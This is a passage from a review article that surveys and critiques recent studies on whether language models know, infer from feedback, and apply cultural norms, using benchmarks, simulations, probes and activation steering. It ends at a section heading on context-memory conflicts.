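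The models also made societies look too similar. Their estimates for a given scenario varied across societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. Within a society, the models spread their ratings more widely than the respondents did, so the similarity doesn't come from a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. Eriksson and colleagues can't tell whether the models lack information about particular societies or the prompts fail to bring it out. Prompting in the local language restored 22 to 69 percent of the missing variation, which suggests that prompts are part of the problem. But in a closer check on four countries, the added variation matched the real differences better for only two of the four models.

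The same team also asked the models what the ratings would have been twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated change with an older survey of 26 of the societies. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 predicted the changes weakly, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.23. Both correlations fell to around zero without the ten scenarios about listening to music on headphones. It is easy to guess that headphones have become more acceptable, so these two models seem to have inferred little beyond that one obvious change. GPT-5.4 showed no ability to predict the changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with a correlation of 0.46, or 0.35 without the headphone scenarios.

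### Models as cultural archives

Much of what people know about their own culture is about what happens next, such as the steps between a marriage proposal and a wedding. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, tried to extract this kind of knowledge from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. They asked it for assertions of the form "if someone does A, then B", where B might be what the person must do beforehand, what they will probably do next, or how it affects others. They then had the model fill in the steps between A and B and continue from B, and repeated this three times. After removing duplicates, they had 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

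Two native speakers per country judged a sample of GPT-4o's assertions. They accepted 81 to 97 percent of the English assertions as correct, but considered only 40 to 81 percent specific to the country. The gap was widest for the Arabic assertions about Egypt, where 83 percent were correct and 13 percent specific. GPT-4o mostly described things that happen in Egypt and in many other places, much as OLMo-7B mentioned chicken and jeans for people of every culture.

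Tonga and colleagues conclude that models express their cultural knowledge best in English. Their figures support this for correctness in all four non-English-speaking countries, and for specificity in all but Indonesia. On the coherence of whole chains, English scored higher for China and Egypt, but Japanese scored much higher for Japan (64 percent of chains, against 43 percent for English) and Indonesian scored slightly higher for Indonesia.

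The word "archive" suggests that the model stored these chains and the prompts retrieved them. The method can't show this, because repeatedly asking for the next plausible step could also make a model invent a plausible sequence, and the judges assessed whether the result was right, not where it came from. In *AI models are becoming cultural archives* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where Tonga works, he says the hypothesis is that models may encode "patterns of inference" from culturally situated text, which is closer to inference than to an archive. The article leaves open how models encode the knowledge.

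The team also tested whether the extracted material helps smaller models, of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, answer multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Adding five assertions or one chain to the prompt raised the average score on Indonesian culture by about 1 point. On Arab culture the average change ranged from −1.5 to +0.4 points, although Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49 to 60 percent with assertions in Arabic. The chains helped more with writing stories. In English, human judges found the stories more culturally relevant for all nine combinations of model and country.

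Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the average scores by about 4 points. Tonga and colleagues take this as a sign that cultural common sense relies more on intuition than on stepwise logic, which would count against the idea that models can reason their way to a norm. But on the Arab questions, all three instruction-tuned models fell from between 49 and 57 percent to about 34 percent, and guessing among three options gives 33. Because three different models all fell close to chance, the cause looks more like a problem with the answer format than faulty reasoning.

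### Learning from repeated encounters

The model gets no feedback in any of these studies. People who move abroad learn much of what they know about local norms by making mistakes and noticing how others react. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) simulates this with 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. A Gemini model wrote the scenarios around norms from *CultureForest*, which draws on the Cultural Atlas, and CultureBank, which draws on social media.

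In each scenario, a learner model talks to a character played by a larger model, Gemma4-31B. The learner has a goal but no information about the norms. In one example, it manages an orchard and wants a freight contract from Stacey Wilson, a logistics director in New Zealand. Stacey is relaxed and friendly, but the norms require the learner to be direct about its expectations, appeal to common sense, and not reopen agreed points. Gemma4-31B is instructed to refuse the contract unless the learner follows every norm, and never to explain why.

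After at most four turns, a judge model, Gemma4-31B, scores the conversation. The learner gets 1 if it followed all the norms, 0 if it followed them only in part, and −1 if it violated any. An average of 0 means that full successes and violations were equally common. The score becomes the learner's "social reputation", which it can see.

Liu and colleagues tested six learners with 2 to 8 billion parameters in four conditions. In the first, the learner simply talked. In the second, it wrote a sentence of reasoning about the situation and the norms before each reply. The third added a turn-by-turn memory, in which the learner updated notes on what the other person believed and wanted. The fourth instead added a reflective memory, in which the learner reviewed the transcript and the change in its reputation after each conversation and wrote general rules for next time. Each learner went through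 50 scenarios per culture three times, and the scores for the two memory conditions are averages over the second and third rounds.

| Learner | No aid | Reasoning | Turn-by-turn memory | Reflective memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
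| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Reflective memory gave the best average for every learner. With it, all six learners' scores rose by a statistically significant 0.07 to 0.18 points between the first round and the later two, with most of the rise in the second round. With turn-by-turn memory, only Qwen3-4B improved significantly. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates pick up noise. That is plausible, but timing is not the only difference, because learners are explicitly asked for the cultural norm behind the exchange in reflective memory and about one person's state of mind in turn-by-turn memory.

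Reflective memory also helped when the conversations were in other languages. Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-8B held them in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic, with the settings and instructions still in English. Reflective memory raised Gemma4-E4B's average from 0.12 to 0.33 and Qwen3-8B's from −0.15 to −0.06. In English, it also raised the average of a larger learner, Qwen3-32B, from 0.18 to 0.31.

The simulation seems reasonably sound. People from the five cultures found 96 of 100 sampled scenarios plausible, and human checkers accepted 92 percent of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 60. An automated check found that the character gave away the norm in 8 percent of a sample of successful conversations. Such leaks are too rare to explain the results, although a leak in the first round would help in later rounds.

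### What carried over to new scenarios

The gains over the three rounds don't show that the learners acquired general norms. When a learner starts a conversation, the system retrieves its notes from the two most similar scenarios, and the closest match is always the same scenario from an earlier round. In the second round, for example, the orchard manager meets Stacey again with notes on how their last meeting went. Doing better the second time requires some learning from feedback, but the manager may have learned only to give Stacey figures.

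The claim of generalisation therefore depends on a separate test, in which Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-8B used their notes in scenarios they had never played. Gemma4-E4B scored 0.12 points higher with notes than without, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.06 higher. On the repeated scenarios the gains had been 0.21 and 0.18, so Gemma4-E4B kept a little over half of its gain and Qwen3-8B kept a third. Both models' scores rose in every culture, except for Qwen3-8B's in Saudi Arabia.

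Even this smaller gain has several possible explanations. The new scenarios may rest on the same or similar norms as the old ones, since all the norms for a country come from the same two sources. The notes may also contain advice that would help anywhere, such as letting the host set the pace. Giving the learner its Japanese notes in French scenarios would be a simple check, but Liu and colleagues didn't try it. If those notes helped as much as the French ones, the learner would have picked up general courtesy rather than French norms.

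The learner may instead be recalling the norm. Its instructions don't state the culture, but the names and places usually reveal it. Stacey's office, for example, is near Hastings in Hawke's Bay. After a refusal, the learner may draw on what it learned in training about doing business in New Zealand. The feedback would then be bringing out latent knowledge, which the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting, and the learner would not be inferring anything new.

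### Comparing the inferred norms with the true ones

If the learners had inferred the norms, their notes should state them. Liu and colleagues compared the notes with the documented norms using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Every learner's notes were clearly closer to the documented norms than randomly paired norms from the same culture were to each other.

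This is weak evidence, because similarity of this kind mainly reflects the topic. The learner knows what the conversation was about, so notes on a visit to a Chinese healer will resemble a norm about Chinese medicine whether or not they get the norm right. Two opposite rules about tipping would also look similar. Three examples in the paper, all from Gemma4-E4B, show the problem:

- In New Zealand, the documented norm is that people use humour in business discussions and appreciate it in return. The learner wrote that early meetings call for shared observations about the setting, to build rapport.
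- In Japan, the norm is that the host often gives a short speech of greeting before turning to business. The learner wrote that respecting the host's pace matters more than taking the initiative.
- In China, the norm is that practitioners of traditional medicine emphasise prevention and food as medicine. The learner wrote that one should defer to a master's philosophy of health before making a request.

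All three notes are sensible, and following them would probably please the host. But someone who had read only the notes wouldn't know to make a joke or expect a speech. The learner seems to have found a general attitude that suits the situation but missed the specific custom. This would be a serious weakness for fine-grained norms, which consist of such details.

The similarity scores also don't match the learners' behaviour. For most learners, notes on France and China were closest to the true norms, and those on Japan and New Zealand were furthest from them. Yet the learners behaved best in New Zealand and worst in China and Japan. Liu and colleagues infer that small models can work out norms better than they can act on them. An equally possible explanation is that ordinary friendliness already satisfies many New Zealand norms, whatever the notes contain.

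### Reversing the norms

The study's best control removes the help that stored knowledge could give. Liu and colleagues took three norms from each culture, deleted any mention of the culture and reversed them by hand. "Pay respect to seniors in all situations" became a rule to pay respect to children. Another rule required customers to be dissatisfied, long-winded and rude, often by tipping. Every character was called "Agent 12345" and had an unknown cultural identity. Nothing a model has read about Japan or France would help with this. The learner also couldn't succeed just by following instructions, because the prompt never stated the reversed norm.

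Without memory, Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42, compared with 0.13 on the ordinary norms. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the ordinary score comes from manners the model already had. With reflective memory, the score rose by 0.39 points to −0.03. This gain is larger than the one on ordinary norms, perhaps because there was more room to improve. The model can't have got it by remembering how people behave in some country, so it must have learned something from the refusals and the scores.

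How much the model learned is uncertain. The experiment had only 15 scenarios and one model, and the improvement from round to round was not statistically significant. Violations were still slightly more common than full successes. Some of the reversed rules aren't true opposites, because a learner that is polite to everyone already follows a rule to respect children. If retrieval worked as in the main experiment, each scenario came with earlier notes on that same scenario, and nobody tested whether a reversed norm carries over to a new setting.

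### Invented norms in other settings

Two other teams have tested norms that a model can't have read about, and some of their models were larger. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer (Gemma-3 4B) joins a group of agents that discuss difficult exam questions. The group shares its reasoning only with agents that follow a hidden rule, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". Any other agent gets the reply "No response." Access to the discussion improves the newcomer's answers, so it has a practical reason to learn the rule.

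Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to follow the rules, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. They did much better with an added component that studies the transcripts and edits the newcomer's message to fit, although success varied a lot with the type of rule and the model. Liu and colleagues found reflective memory the most effective aid in their experiment. It also has a separate step for working out what the other side expects, but they didn't compare it with a plain record of past conversations.

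The same experiment also revealed a problem that the reputation scores would not show. In one version, the group's norm was to include a certain symbol, but its members also had the harmless habits of using a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer's description of the norm listed all four as required. In general, the models that followed the norm best also copied the largest number of irrelevant habits, and they kept doing so even when copying carried a penalty. Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or that tracked what the group seemed to enforce, reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

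With real cultures, a model might therefore treat one host's quirk as a national custom. If a Finnish colleague hands out slippers and also happens to serve liquorice, a newcomer has to work out which of the two to expect in other Finnish homes. Interacting with several hosts would help, but only if the model checks what they have in common and what they object to.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moved the problem from conversation to a simple grid world with places such as a café and a clothing store. A newcomer has to run an errand among 5 to 9 other agents while learning one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. Agents can break the norm, but a red X visible to everyone then appears on the offender. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. It then takes its final belief about the norm into new episodes, half of them in a layout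 it hasn't seen, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger than Liu and colleagues' learners. The best model finished its errand without violating the norm in 55.3 percent of episodes. That is far from reliable, but a newcomer that ignored the norm and took the shortest route would never succeed, so the model must have learned many of the norms from what it saw. The models learned mainly from their own violations and made little use of other agents' behaviour, even though the others followed the norm in plain view and at least one of them broke it in every learning period. Fine-tuning hardly improved this.

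A guest who notices a row of boots in the hall is learning from what others do, which is where these models were weak. But one example can be enough here, because a model already knows what boots and slippers are for and that people often take off their shoes to keep a floor clean. A zigzag queue has no such rationale. Models may therefore do better with real customs than with *NormGym*'s, at least when they can guess the custom's purpose.

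## When a model knows a norm, does it apply it?

A model that has stored a norm, or inferred it from a conversation, can still give advice that breaks it. It may fail to retrieve the norm when it is relevant, or retrieve it but misjudge what it requires. *CultureForest*, whose questions come from the Cultural Atlas, tries to separate these failures from cases where the model doesn't know the norm. It covers models from 0.8 billion parameters to large commercial ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced.

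### One question at three levels of difficulty

Each question is based on three norms about the same topic in the same country or region. In one question, a young Afghan man at a family party in Kabul sees his female cousin and wonders how to greet her. The norms are that people gesture with the right hand, that men and women avoid contact after an initial handshake, and that winking at someone of the opposite sex is extremely inappropriate. GPT-4.1 wrote four possible greetings. The man offers his left hand in one, touches his cousin's shoulder in another and winks in a third. Only the fourth respects all three norms: he places his right hand on his chest and keeps his distance.

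At the Easy level, the model picks the best of the four greetings. At the Medium level, it receives them one at a time and judges whether each is appropriate. It gets credit only if all four judgements are right. At the Hard level, it receives no options and writes its own advice.

| Model | Easy, accuracy | Medium, accuracy | Hard, scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92% | 51% | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% | 57 |
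| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 25% | 51 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80% | 0.5% | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 27% | 27 |

The drop from Easy to Medium is partly due to the scoring. A model that judged each greeting correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 52 percent of the time. GPT-5.2's 53 percent is therefore compatible with fairly good individual judgements.

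Phi-3.5-mini's 0.5 percent is well below the 6 percent that tossing a coin for each greeting would give. The model probably gave nearly all the greetings the same verdict, since calling everything appropriate guarantees a score of zero. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) tested seven Persian models on 315 questions about superstitions and customs such as *taarof*, in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. Most of the models showed a similar bias, recognising proper behaviour but failing to reject clear violations. All seven also did worse at applying customs to scenarios than at recalling facts about them, with a gap of 21 percent.

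The Hard score is an average of points given for each norm, not an accuracy. A small model trained for this purpose decides whether the advice satisfies, violates or is neutral towards each norm. Satisfying a norm earns 1 point, violating it loses 1 point, and being neutral loses half a point. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much. *CultureForest* then rescales the average to run from −100 to 100, so advice that is neutral on every norm gets −50. GPT-5.2's score of 51 roughly means that its advice satisfied two thirds of the norms and was neutral on the rest, since 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.33 is about 0.51.

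### Rare violations and frequent silence

On strict norms, which people should never break, GPT-5.2 satisfied the norm in 66 percent of its answers, was neutral in 33.5 percent and violated it in 0.5 percent. The smaller models were neutral in 43 to 56 percent of their answers. No model's violation rate exceeded 1.5 percent on either strict or flexible norms. *CultureForest* interprets the neutral answers as caution, which fits the finding that they were more common on strict norms than on flexible ones.

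But an answer also counts as neutral if it doesn't mention the norm. Someone who tells the Afghan man to put his hand on his chest is giving good advice, and few people would think to add that he shouldn't wink. Although some neutral answers are evasive, others probably just omit advice the questioner didn't need.

The exact violation rates are also unreliable. The labelling model agreed with human labels on 81 to 86 percent of answers from models it hadn't been trained on. It mostly did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did as judges, but an error rate of 14 to 19 percent is far too high to measure a violation rate of half a percent.

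Scores also varied widely between countries. At the Hard level, GPT-5.2 scored 83 points higher on its best country than on its worst, and most models scored poorly on the same countries. Larger Qwen3.5 models had higher average scores, but the gaps between countries were no smaller.

### Separating knowledge from use

In *CultureForest*, a model counts as knowing a norm if it marks the norm true and its negation false. A model that agrees with everything fails this check, but one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time.

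Each question has three norms, so a model may know none, one, two or all of them. Its overall success rate is then a sum over these four states of knowledge:

P(success) = Σₖ P(success | k norms known) × P(k norms known)

The second factor measures knowledge and the first measures how well the model does with that knowledge. The following numbers are invented.

| Norms known | Model A: share of questions | Model A: success | Model B: share of questions | Model B: success |
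|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 75% |

Model A succeeds on 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60, or 50.5 percent of questions. Model B succeeds on 60 percent, although it knows fewer norms. If model A learned every norm it lacks but got no better at using them, it would reach only 60 percent, because its other failures aren't caused by missing norms.

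GPT-5.2 resembles model B. It had the highest Medium accuracy of the leading models in this analysis, but knew the smallest share of the norms.

*CultureForest* groups the four states into two: questions where the model knows at least two of the norms and questions where it knows at most one. Model A would succeed on 56 percent of the first group and 27.5 percent of the second. The leading models all did better on the first group too. This difference probably overstates the effect of knowing the norms, because questions about widely known norms may also be easier.

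Another problem is that the true-or-false check measures recognition rather than recall. It is much easier for a model to agree that winking is offensive than to mention winking when asked about greetings. When a model passes the check and then fails the question, *CultureForest* attributes the failure to poor reasoning with known norms, but the model may not have retrieved the norm.

An experiment that puts the three norms in the prompt gets around this problem, because the model doesn't have to recall them. Accuracy at the Medium level rose for every model. The leading models gained similar amounts and kept their order, and in the Qwen3.5 family the gains grew with model size at first and then levelled off. The mistakes that remain when the norms are in the prompt can't come from ignorance or poor recall, so *CultureForest* has good grounds for saying that applying norms is a separate bottleneck.

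But some of the remaining mistakes may come from flawed questions. In one Ukrainian question, the norm is that there is "no particular custom or order" for whom to greet first. The answer key marks a man called Maksym as behaving inappropriately because he asks his friends whether they should greet people in a particular order. It is hard to see how anyone can break a norm that there is no rule, and a Ukrainian might find his question odd but harmless.

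### The threshold at 4 billion parameters

The smallest Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, were about equally accurate whether or not they knew the norms. A clear difference appeared at 4 billion parameters, where the models also knew many more norms. *CultureForest* concludes that small models have knowledge they can't use, and that the ability to reason with norms emerges as models get larger.

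Part of this is probably a floor effect. In the main results, the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 7 percent at the Medium level, about what coin tossing would give, so it had no room to do worse on norms it didn't know. Small models may also pass the true-or-false check by luck more often, which would mix unknown norms into the known group and blur any difference between the groups. An easier test might well move the threshold below 4 billion parameters.

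### Right answers without the norm

Models sometimes succeed on questions whose norms they don't seem to know, and *CultureForest* examines three such cases.

- A foreign businessperson in Nepal asks for a lower price after the deal has been agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that this would be bad faith in most business cultures, so a general default gave the right answer.
- A woman applying for a Philippine passport leaves out her mother's maiden name. The model recalled that the form requires it. This looks like ordinary recall of a related fact, which the true-or-false check had missed.
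- DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected Maksym's behaviour partly because a fixed order would spoil a relaxed gathering. It also objected to him giving his name to someone he had already met, although the question was designed so that giving his first name counts as correct.

The last case shows that a right verdict can rest partly on a wrong reason, which an accuracy score doesn't reveal.

### Taboos hidden in ordinary requests

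The questions in *CultureForest* ask outright what is appropriate, which prompts the model to consider manners, but users often don't ask. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to requests that seem harmless but contain a hidden taboo. Its benchmark, CulShield, covers 2,021 taboos in 77 countries and territories.

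Giving a Chinese man a green hat is taboo because it implies that his wife is unfaithful. A direct question would be whether such a gift is acceptable. In a "cultural trap", a user might instead request a cheerful card to go with the green hat they have bought for a Chinese colleague (an invented example). He et al. also asked whether a Saudi Arabian would mind a green hat, to see whether models object to things that are fine.

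The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fell for 64 to 92 percent of the traps. He and colleagues then split GPT-4o-mini's English results by whether the model knew the taboo:

| | Respected the taboo | Violated the taboo |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the taboo | 27% | 68% |
| Didn't know the taboo | 1% | 3% |

By these figures, the model violated 71 percent of the taboos it knew and 73 percent of those it didn't. The group of taboos it didn't know is small, but knowing a taboo seems to have made hardly any difference to whether the model violated it.

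The measure of knowledge looks lenient, though. GPT-4o-mini answered 76 percent of the direct questions correctly, yet in the table it counts as knowing 95 percent of the taboos. Because the questions are yes-or-no, some of that apparent knowledge is bound to be lucky guessing. A stricter measure would probably move some violations from the top row to the bottom row, but only a very large shift would close the gap.

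Violation rates of 64 to 92 percent are far above the rates of around 1 percent in *CultureForest*, partly because the two tests treat silence differently. If a model writes the card and never mentions what the hat means, He and colleagues count a violation, because the answer overlooks the taboo. *CultureForest* would rate an answer that doesn't mention a norm as neutral. The tests also make different requests, and models give cautious advice when asked how to behave but simply write the card when asked for one.

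Models violated taboos more often when the taboos came from cultures close to the language of the question. For GPT-4o-mini in English, the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47. Perhaps only an unfamiliar setting signals that customs might matter.

Fine-tuning reduced the problem. Training Qwen3-8B on other trap questions mixed with questions from the World Values Survey raised the share of taboos it both knew and respected in English from 29 to 75 percent. But training on trap questions alone lowered accuracy on direct questions from 76 to 69 percent, which He and colleagues attribute to the model overreacting to sensitive words while ignoring the cultural context.

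### Noticing where a user is from

A model may also need to work out which culture's conventions apply. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) studied this with units of measurement in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*. Nearly every country has standard units, so there is little dispute about the right answer, although units aren't norms of conduct.

In the CAPRI dataset, a user chats with a bot about a picture and asks, for example, what temperature a thermometer shows. The user never says where they are from, but may be called Antoine and give a phone number in the French format. The answer should be in Celsius for this user, but in Fahrenheit for an American. The conversations cover ten countries and five quantities, including distance and price. The models tested were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is built for fast everyday use, and open models of 2 to 32 billion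 parameters.

Miao and colleagues tested separately whether models could identify a user's country and whether they used the unit expected there. When asked which country the user came from, the best model of each family was right about 80 percent of the time with one cue and almost always with two. When models only had to answer the question about the picture, their choice of unit improved much more slowly as cues were added, even though the prompt told them to suit the user's cultural background. People who had lived in the countries gave the expected unit in 91 percent of conversations, so the cues were clear enough for humans.

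According to the paper's title, models infer the context but fail to apply it. The two tests don't quite establish this, because a model that can name Antoine's country when asked may not have worked it out while reading the thermometer. The model could be failing to make the inference unprompted or failing to act on it.

Two further results suggest that both play a part. When the user said "I am from France", the gap between naming the country and choosing the unit narrowed for every model except Llama-3.2-11B, but it didn't close, so some of the failure is in linking a known country to its units. When the prompt told models to infer the user's background before answering, the best models chose units as accurately as they named countries, though the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still lagged.

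This may explain why step-by-step reasoning helps in some studies and not in others. General reasoning gave only modest gains on *CultureForest*, and on CAPRI it helped less than the specific instruction to identify the user's background. Reasoning seems to help most when it makes the model take a step it would otherwise skip.

For less standardised conventions, even stating the user's country had little effect. Miao and colleagues asked models to choose between words such as "afternoon" and "evening" for a time, or "few" and "some" for a quantity. Adding the country changed the three largest models' answers in only 3 to 9 percent of conversations. Nobody knows how often the answers should have changed, because these words have no official definitions.

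### The explicit–implicit localisation gap

The language of a question is another clue to culture. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is correct there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap.

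Each test question offers an American answer and a local one. For example, a model chooses which of two names is more likely "here". The gap is the model's accuracy on English questions that begin "I live in Turkey" minus its accuracy on the same questions in Turkish with no country named. The test also covers Russian, French and Bengali. For most of the seven models, the gap was above 10 points, and it reached 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's fell from 35 points at 9 billion parameters to 22 at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1's fell from 37 points at 8 billion to 20 at 70 billion.

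This measure changes both the language and whether a country is mentioned, so a model that reads Bengali badly will also show a large gap. But when Veselovsky and colleagues put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or currency, in front of the question, the gap fell dramatically for all models and languages. One word can't make a model better at reading Bengali, so most of the gap seems to reflect knowledge that the model has but that the language of the question alone doesn't bring out.

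Surprisingly, one word was enough here, although two cues weren't enough in CAPRI. A likely reason is that the model was given the local answer here as one of two options, whereas in CAPRI it had to produce the unit itself.

When a model wrote short stories, naming the country made them more alike and more stereotyped. A user who mentions living in Turkey may therefore get a story that is more Turkish but also more predictable.

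### Reasoning in the culture's own language

If an English question brings out mostly Anglo-American associations, a model might recall more about Korea by reasoning in Korean. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained five open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to choose which language to reason in. They first taught each model to reason in 30 languages, using its own translations of its reasoning on 200 questions. They then had each model answer 4,413 cultural questions, reasoning once in English and once in another language, and trained it on whichever attempt gave the better answer.

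The table shows the effect on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge in 45 regions. Each model can also answer without reasoning first.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.9 → 72.7% | 68.8 → 68.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.2 → 81.6% | 75.5 → 76.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 → 82.0% | 78.8 → 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.6 → 49.0% | 29.6 → 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.2 → 60.9% | 35.0 → 51.1% |

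Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning in a language associated with the culture makes recall more efficient and accurate. The two smaller Qwen3 models fit this conclusion, because they improved mainly when they reasoned. But the two DeepSeek models improved even more without reasoning, when they had no reasoning language to choose. Something else in the training must have helped them, perhaps practice with the format or with cultural questions in general.

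Ye and colleagues also say that the training added no knowledge. The model did write every answer itself, but a judge picked the better of two by comparing both with the correct cultural information. Training only on the better answers therefore gave the model some information about which ones were right. The gains are still evidence of latent knowledge, since the judge could pick a good answer only if the model had produced one. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the choice of language.

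### Gods that models recognise but can't name

These studies all compare a model's answers to different prompts. Other researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a culture, from the activations alone.

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, applied probes to 18 open models of 1.2 to about 34 billion parameters. They listed who fills each of 27 mythological roles, such as sun god, in ten traditions from Greek to Finnish and Mesopotamian. They then compared three measures, averaged over the models:

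- The probe identified the tradition from the activations for a figure's name and role 79 percent of the time.
- Given the tradition and the role, the models picked the right name from ten options 67 percent of the time.
- When they had to produce the name themselves, they were right 26 percent of the time.

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but lose them when they generate an answer. In every model, the most common result was that the probe identified the tradition but the model gave a wrong name.

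The probe result is weaker support for this than it looks. A classifier given only the spelling of the names already reached 60 percent, since a name like "Amaterasu" looks Japanese. More importantly, the probe identifies the tradition from a name, whereas the generation task requires the model to produce a name from the tradition. Plenty of people could tell that Väinämöinen is Finnish but couldn't name the Finnish god of the forest, because they never knew the name, not because they are suppressing it.

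Comparing choosing with producing is fairer, because both tasks start from the tradition and the role. Even strong models do much better at choosing. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 95 percent of the time and produced the right name 43 percent of the time. As with the true-or-false check in *CultureForest*, recognition is much better than recall.

The wrong answers also suggest weak recall. If a model had learned the right name but defaulted to a more famous god, it should give that god consistently. But when a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time, which looks more like guessing. The scoring may also make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the expected answer for the Norse "supreme sky god" is Thor, although the paper notes that Odin is the chief Norse sky god.

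The language of the question also mattered. The models named Chinese and Finnish figures slightly better when asked in those languages, and Greek and Egyptian figures much better when asked in English. When an answer counted as correct if the model gave it in either language, the models named 8 percentage points more of the figures than in the better language alone. They already knew those extra names, so the claim of latent knowledge holds for at least some of the failures.

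### Reading information and using it

Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Activations can contain a clue to a culture, such as the spelling of a name, that doesn't affect the model's answer.

To show that a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Chelombitko and colleagues copied activations from a prompt about one tradition into a prompt about another. In the most sensitive layer, this switched the model's preference to the other tradition's name in 40 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model. That layer was usually in the last quarter of the network, where the next word is nearly determined, so it is unsurprising that changing it changes the answer. The result is weaker evidence about whether the model uses the information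 that probes find in earlier layers. Researchers can also test for use by blocking a model's attention to part of its prompt.

In a related method called steering, researchers add a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push its output in some direction. Veselovsky and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations with and without cultural context. Adding this difference to Gemma2-9B's activations made its answers more local without any mention of a country in the prompt. Steering worked across languages, and a difference computed from questions about names also worked on questions about cities. Unlike naming the country in the prompt, steering kept the model's stories varied.

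Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, built a finer tool with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as tea or olive oil. The researchers found the features that best distinguished 4,334 statements about 22 countries, averaged them for each country and subtracted the average for the others. They added the result to the activations of three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

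A probe scored 53 percent at identifying the right country in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing. In the steering experiment, two models judged whether steering or the prompt "I am from [country]" produced the story more faithful to the culture. For Gemma-2-9B, steering won 48 percent of the comparisons and lost 24 percent. When the judges chose the story that mentioned rarer cultural details, steering won 53 percent and lost 17 percent.

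Steering gives better evidence of latent knowledge than a probe can. It pushes the model towards a country as a whole, which seems too crude a signal to carry the name of an obscure festival, so such details must come from the model's own weights. However, the judges were also language models and may have accepted some invented details as rare ones. Steering also puts a model in a state that it might never reach by itself, so it shows that the model can use this knowledge but not that it normally does.

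Stories are also an easy test to pass, because almost any authentic detail makes a story about Turkey more Turkish. A general push towards Turkey probably wouldn't help a model judge when a guest should stop declining tea and accept it.

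## What does a model do when the prompt contradicts what it knows?

In most of the studies so far, the prompt gave the model either true information about a culture or none at all. Real prompts also contain mistakes. A user may repeat advice from an old guidebook, or a search tool may return a web page that confuses two countries. If the model has stored the right norm, the text in the prompt then contradicts the knowledge in the model's weights, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict.

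Arif and colleagues designed their benchmark, CultureLens, to include such conflicts. (A benchmark in *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) has the same name but tests whether models write interviews from an insider's or an outsider's viewpoint.)

### Eight versions of each question

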